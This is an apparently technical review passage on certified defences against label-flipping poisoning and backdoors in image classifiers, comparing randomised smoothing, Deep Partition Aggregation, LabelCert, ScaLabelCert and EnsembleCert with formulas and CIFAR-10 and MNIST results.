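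The choice of encoder may matter even more. DINOv2 was trained on web photographs that resemble those in CIFAR-10, and a vote among nearest neighbours in its feature space classifies 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Both scores depend on images of the same class lying close together in that space, which might not happen with medical scans or satellite images because they differ from most of DINOv2's training data. Dey and Islam did not test such data. They also tested only deletion, so it is unknown whether correcting the suspect labels or giving them less weight would remove more of the dog-to-cat backdoor. An attacker who knows which audit the defender uses can also make that audit less effective.

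A defender with an encoder as accurate as DINOv2 could build the classifier on its features instead of training a ResNet-32, which reaches only 92.6% accuracy even with correct labels. The labels would still need an audit, because FLIP's labels achieved a 40.2% attack success rate even when only the last layer of the pretrained vision transformer was trained on them.

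## Guarantees against a limited number of flipped labels

A certificate is a proof that changing up to r training labels cannot alter the classifier's prediction for a given test image. The number r is called the certified radius. The proof covers every possible choice of up to r flips, including those made by attacks that nobody has invented yet. An audit for planted labels can remove most of a backdoor, but it comes with no guarantee of how many flips it will catch.

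A certified prediction can still be wrong. A classifier that answers "cat" to every image has an unlimited certified radius, because flipping training labels never changes its answer. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the fraction of test images that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. On a balanced test set, a classifier that always gives the same answer has a certified accuracy of 50% for two classes and 10% for ten, however many labels the attacker flips.

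The labels the defender receives may already be poisoned. Suppose an attacker has flipped 20 of them and a prediction has a certified radius of 30. Training on the original labels would have given the same answer, because they differ from the received ones in only 20 places, so the attack has failed on this image. If the attacker flipped 40, the proof is still valid, but the certified answer may be one that the attacker chose. The defender can't tell these cases apart without knowing how many labels the attacker flipped.

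A certificate also applies only to one exact image. Adding a backdoor trigger to a photograph makes it a different input, with its own certified radius.

### Hiding the attacker's flips among random ones

Rosenfeld and colleagues built their certified classifier with randomised smoothing, which hides the attacker's flips among random ones. Each run of the procedure copies the label file, flips each label in the copy with probability q, trains a classifier on the copy and classifies the test image. The smoothed classifier gives the majority answer over infinitely many hypothetical runs, each with fresh random flips, and p is the share of runs that agree with it.

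Two label files that differ in r places produce noisy copies that overlap, and the overlap grows with q. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, is in this case

r(1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q)

It falls to zero at q = 0.5, where the noise wipes out the labels altogether. By a general theorem on smoothing, both files lead to the same majority answer if the divergence is at most −½ log(4p(1 − p)). Solving for r gives

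r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q)))

The certified radius is the largest whole number that satisfies this:

| Noise q | Majority share p | Certified flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 0.99 | 19 |
| 0.4 | 0.9999 | 48 |

For the same share p of classifiers voting for the majority label, adding more noise to the training labels increases the number of flips the guarantee covers. But classifiers trained on noisier labels agree less often, so a large p is harder to reach.

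With K classes, each random flip moves the label to one of the other K − 1 classes with equal probability, as in symmetric noise. The bound becomes

r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − Kq/(K − 1)) log(q/((1 − q)(K − 1))))

For ten classes, q = 0.1 and p = 0.9999 certify one flip instead of two.

Measuring p by experiment would be very expensive. To show with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.9999, a defender would have to train about 30,000 classifiers and see all of them agree. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this by using a least-squares classifier on fixed features, whose prediction is a weighted sum of the labels. Random flips then change the score by a sum of independent amounts, one for each label. A standard inequality, the Chernoff bound, limits the probability that such a sum crosses the decision threshold. For any t > 0,

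Pr[score ≤ threshold] ≤ average of exp(t(threshold − score))

Because the flips are independent, the average on the right is a product with one factor per label. A computer can then quickly find the t that gives the smallest bound, which gives a guaranteed minimum for p without random sampling.

At q = 0.0001, certifying 23 flips requires that less than about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸⁵ of the runs disagree with the majority. Such a small share is possible because random noise at that level leaves all labels in a file of 1,800 unchanged about 84% of the time, and dozens of influential labels would have to flip together to reverse a secure prediction. Rosenfeld and colleagues needed high-precision arithmetic for these numbers, and the computation became too slow below q = 0.0001.

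### Certified accuracy with smoothing

On dog-versus-fish classification, the smoothed classifier with q = 0.0001 had a certified accuracy of 81.3% at 23 flips, which were enough to reduce the undefended network's accuracy to less than 1%. The certified accuracy was 51.7% at 100 flips. At 150 flips it was 32.7%, lower than always predicting the same class would guarantee. Rosenfeld and colleagues also attacked their own classifier, and its accuracy stayed fairly close to the certified minimum, so the guarantees were not much weaker than its actual robustness.

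Smoothing may not account for all of the improvement over the undefended network, because the two classifiers also used different pretrained networks and final layers. The smoothed classifier's features came from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet without the dog and fish images. The guarantee therefore covers the 1,800 dog and fish labels but not the labels used to train the ResNet-50, which the defender has to trust.

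The task of telling the digit 1 from the digit 7, with 13,007 training labels, shows the trade-off in the choice of q. The table gives certified accuracy:

| Noise q | 1 flip | 100 flips | 1,000 flips | 2,000 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 94.0% | 89.2% | 57.3% | 40.9% |
| 0.4 | 86.6% | 82.5% | 62.8% | 50.7% |
| 0.45 | 78.6% | 75.4% | 65.6% | 59.5% |
| 0.475 | 72.9% | 71.2% | 66.7% | 63.8% |

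More noise lowers accuracy when few labels are flipped and raises it when many are. Even with that gain, accuracy at 2,000 flips is 63.8%, only about 14 points higher than always giving the same answer would achieve.

On CIFAR-10, the lowest noise level, q = 0.012, gave the highest certified accuracy at every number of flips in the detailed results. Certified accuracy was 71.8% at one flip, 62.3% at 100, 44.9% at 200 and 12.0% at 400. It stayed at 50% or more up to 175 flips, or 0.35% of the labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues give q = 0.12 for the 175-flip result, but their detailed figures fit 0.012. The features came from SimCLR, which trains an encoder on images without labels.

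*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) found a similar difference between two-class and ten-class tasks when the attacker can alter images as well as labels. Adding label noise to bagging, which trains many classifiers on random samples of the data, improved the certificates only on the two-class tasks.

The smoothing bound can be far below the number of flips needed to reverse a prediction. In the earlier example of 1,800 labels whose contributions sum to 0.40, an attacker needs 151 flips. The bound certifies about 66 flips at q = 0.0001, 36 at q = 0.1 and 17 at q = 0.4. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe a tighter version that certifies about twice as many flips for the same p, but it takes much more computation.

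In their experiments, they also set λ, the penalty on the weights, using an estimate of the noise in the labels. An attacker's flips could change that estimate, which would change λ and the contribution of every label. The proof does not account for this, so the certificates strictly hold only if the defender fixes λ without looking at the labels.

### Voting across separate parts of the data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit the damage from each flip by dividing the labels among many classifiers. For label poisoning, the method works as follows:

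1. Divide the training images into k parts, using only the images and not their labels.
2. Train one classifier for each part. It can learn from all the training images without labels, but it gets the labels for its own part only.
3. Let the k classifiers vote on each test image. In a tie, the class that comes first in the list of classes wins.

A label flip affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 100 classifiers cast 60 votes for "cat", 30 for "dog" and 10 for "truck". Each flip can take one vote from "cat" and give it to "dog", which closes the gap by two. After 15 flips the vote is 45 to 45, and "cat" still wins if it comes first in the list. The certified radius is therefore 15. If "dog" came first, 15 flips would be enough to change the answer and the radius would be 14. In general, with n_c votes for the winning class c, the radius is

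⌊(n_c − max over j ≠ c of (n_j + 1[j < c]))/2⌋

where 1[j < c] is 1 if class j comes before class c in the list and 0 otherwise, and the brackets round down.

The classifiers must learn their features without the labels that the attacker can change. If all 100 classifiers shared an encoder trained on the whole label file, a single flip could alter the features of every image and change any number of votes. Smoothing has the same requirement, because each term in its weighted sum depends on the features. Learning features from the images alone is safe, because label poisoning changes only the labels.

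Training also has to be repeatable. Two runs of ordinary training on the same data can produce different networks, so a network's vote could change even if the attacker never touched its part of the data. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the images in each part before training and fix the seed of the random number generator.

Even a unanimous vote among k classifiers, each trained on a separate part of the training set, guarantees a prediction against at most k/2 flipped labels, so guarantees against many flips require many parts. With 1,000 parts, the limit is 500 flips, but each classifier for CIFAR-10 has only about 50 labels, or five per class, and therefore depends heavily on good features.

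At least half of all CIFAR-10 test images had a correct prediction with a certified radius above 300 flips. The figure was over 600 flips, or 1% of the labels, on MNIST and 176 flips on a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes. Without an attack, the vote classified more than 93% of MNIST images correctly, compared with less than 60% for smoothing. Part of that difference arises because Rosenfeld and colleagues described each MNIST image with only 30 simple combinations of its pixels, while Levine and Feizi used deep networks.

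The guarantee becomes much weaker if the attacker can also add or remove images. The classifiers can then no longer learn from one another's images, and replacing an image counts as two changes. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, the guarantee covered up to nine insertions or deletions. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) later improved the method for these broader attacks in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*.

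### Exact certificates for small datasets

Partition voting assumes that one well-chosen flip is always enough to change a classifier's vote. This assumption is safe but often far too pessimistic, especially when each part of the training set has thousands of labels. An exact certificate instead gives the largest number of flips that a prediction is guaranteed to withstand. Researchers can use exact certificates to compare classifiers fairly, whereas with a certificate that gives only a lower limit, a classifier may look weak just because the limit is loose.

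*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) introduced LabelCert, the first exact certificate for neural networks against label flips. The attacker's problem of choosing which labels to flip is hard to solve because it includes training a classifier. For a support vector machine, a fixed set of equations and inequalities completely describes the outcome of training. LabelCert adds these conditions to the attacker's problem and rewrites every product of unknowns in linear form, with some unknowns restricted to 0 or 1. A standard solver then finds the lowest score that any permitted set of flips can produce for the original prediction. If this score is positive, no permitted set of flips can change the prediction, and if it is negative, the solver has found a set that does.

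To apply this to a neural network, LabelCert treats the network's layers as infinitely wide. Training such a network barely moves any single weight, and a fixed table called the neural tangent kernel describes how the examples influence one another. Its entry Q(i, j) measures how much a small training step on example i changes the output for example j, averaged over random starting weights. The product h·h′ measures the same effect for the final layer alone. An infinitely wide network trained with the soft-margin loss, which support vector machines use, makes the same predictions as a support vector machine with this kernel.

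A certificate from LabelCert is only approximate for an ordinary network, whose layers have finite width. If the narrowest layer has w units, the network's output differs from that of the support vector machine by at most a constant times log w/√w, with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows. Going from 1,000 units to a million reduces log w/√w only about sixteenfold, from 0.22 to 0.014.

LabelCert is also slow. It needs three binary variables for every labelled example, and in the worst case its computing time grows exponentially with the number of variables. Sabanayagam and colleagues tested it on graphs, such as citation networks, with 10 or 20 labels per class, but did not test it on images. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) has since certified robustness to label flips on much larger graphs.

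Certified accuracy usually assumes that the attacker can choose a new set of flips for every test example, although the defender normally trains only one classifier. In their graph experiments, Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore also computed collective certificates, which assume that the attacker must use one set of flips against the whole test set. On a two-class citation network with 20% of the labels flipped, none of the graph networks had any prediction that was safe from an attack aimed at it alone. But no single attack could change more than 60% of the predictions of the networks they plotted. Certified accuracy is therefore the right measure for an attacker with one target, but it can greatly overstate the danger from an attacker who wants to do general damage.

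### Exact certificates on CIFAR-10

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, made exact certificates fast enough for CIFAR-10. Their method, ScaLabelCert, relies on the setting C, which caps the weight αᵢ that a support vector machine can give to each training example. Training adjusts the weights to minimise an objective, whose slope with respect to αᵢ is

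Σⱼ yᵢyⱼαⱼQ(i, j) − 1

No αⱼ can exceed C, so the slope is at most C Σⱼ |Q(i, j)| − 1. If C is small enough to keep this at or below zero for every i, raising a weight never makes the objective worse, and every weight ends at C whatever the labels are. The score for a test image t is then proportional to Σᵢ yᵢQ(t, i), so the attacker's problem no longer involves any training.

Computing the certificate now takes only sorting and adding. For two classes, ScaLabelCert counts how many labels an attacker must flip to change the prediction, starting with the labels that contribute most. In the example of 1,800 labels, the certified radius is exactly 150 if ties go to the original prediction. With more classes, it counts the flips required for each other class to overtake the predicted one, then subtracts one from the smallest count.

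The same calculation works for kernel regression, which corresponds to an infinitely wide network trained with a penalised squared loss. It therefore also works, without any random flips, for a least-squares classifier like the one Rosenfeld and colleagues smoothed, as long as λ is fixed.

On CIFAR-10, a single support vector machine certified by ScaLabelCert kept a non-trivial certified accuracy up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. Levine and Feizi's partition vote certified no predictions beyond 500 flips.

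The certified model is very simple, however. It takes SimCLR features as input and corresponds to an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and no non-linear function. Its kernel is essentially the product of two feature vectors. With every weight at the cap, the classifier compares a test image with the sum of the feature vectors in each class, much as the prototype score does. It is hard to attack because each labelled image contributes only about one five-thousandth of its class's sum. A defender can also avoid the wide-network assumption by using the kernel classifier itself, for which the certificate is exact.

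The same researchers' second method, EnsembleCert, improves the certified radius for partition voting. Suppose ten classifiers choose between two classes and vote 7 to 3 for "cat", with ties going to "cat". The standard formula certifies two flips. But "dog" needs three more votes to win, and the three easiest classifiers to change might need 20, 25 and 30 flips. The attacker then needs 75 flips, so the certified radius is 74. EnsembleCert gets these counts from ScaLabelCert and finds the set of votes that takes the fewest flips to change. With more than two classes, it also considers moving votes from the leader to a third class. Finding the exact count for each classifier and class is then too slow, so EnsembleCert uses a lower limit, which came very close to an upper limit in the experiments.

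Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that fewer parts could give larger certificates. The table shows results for kernel regression with a strong penalty on the weights. The median radius is the number of flips that half of the correctly classified test images withstand.

| Dataset | Number of parts | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 173 |
| MNIST | 12 | 356 |
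| MNIST | 1,200 | 82 |

With a weak penalty, more parts instead gave larger certificates. A weakly penalised classifier depends heavily on individual labels, so one flip often changes its vote, as the standard formula assumes. A strongly penalised one already withstands many flips, and dividing its labels among 1,000 small classifiers removes that protection. On the digits 1 and 7, a single kernel regression trained on all the labels still had nearly 80% certified accuracy at the point where the best partition vote had fallen to zero.

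These results show that a large number of parts is not always necessary. Levine and Feizi had already certified more than 300 flips on CIFAR-10 with the standard formula and better classifiers, so 219 is not a record. Their figure is also stricter, because it refers to half of all test images, not just half of those classified correctly.

Certification also takes noticeable time. On CIFAR-10, EnsembleCert with support vector machines averaged about 5 seconds per test image with 50 parts and nearly two minutes with 500.

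### The cost in accuracy

All these methods make the classifier less sensitive to individual labels, which usually makes it less accurate when nobody attacks. The smoothed classifier for the digits 1 and 7 reached 94.5% accuracy, compared with 99.1% for the undefended network. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed classifier reached about 72%, while ordinary training on the official labels reached 92.9% in the experiments by Wei and colleagues. Smoothing causes only part of that gap, because ordinary training can adapt the features to the labels, which a certified classifier must not do.

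ScaLabelCert loses some accuracy because it keeps C small. Mohgaonkar and colleagues acknowledge that such a small C may not give the best clean accuracy, but found that accuracy remained competitive with larger values on the same features. A better encoder, such as DINOv2, might recover more of the lost accuracy than a better certificate would. But none of these certificates used DINOv2 features, and a defender who used them would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the encoder or its training data.
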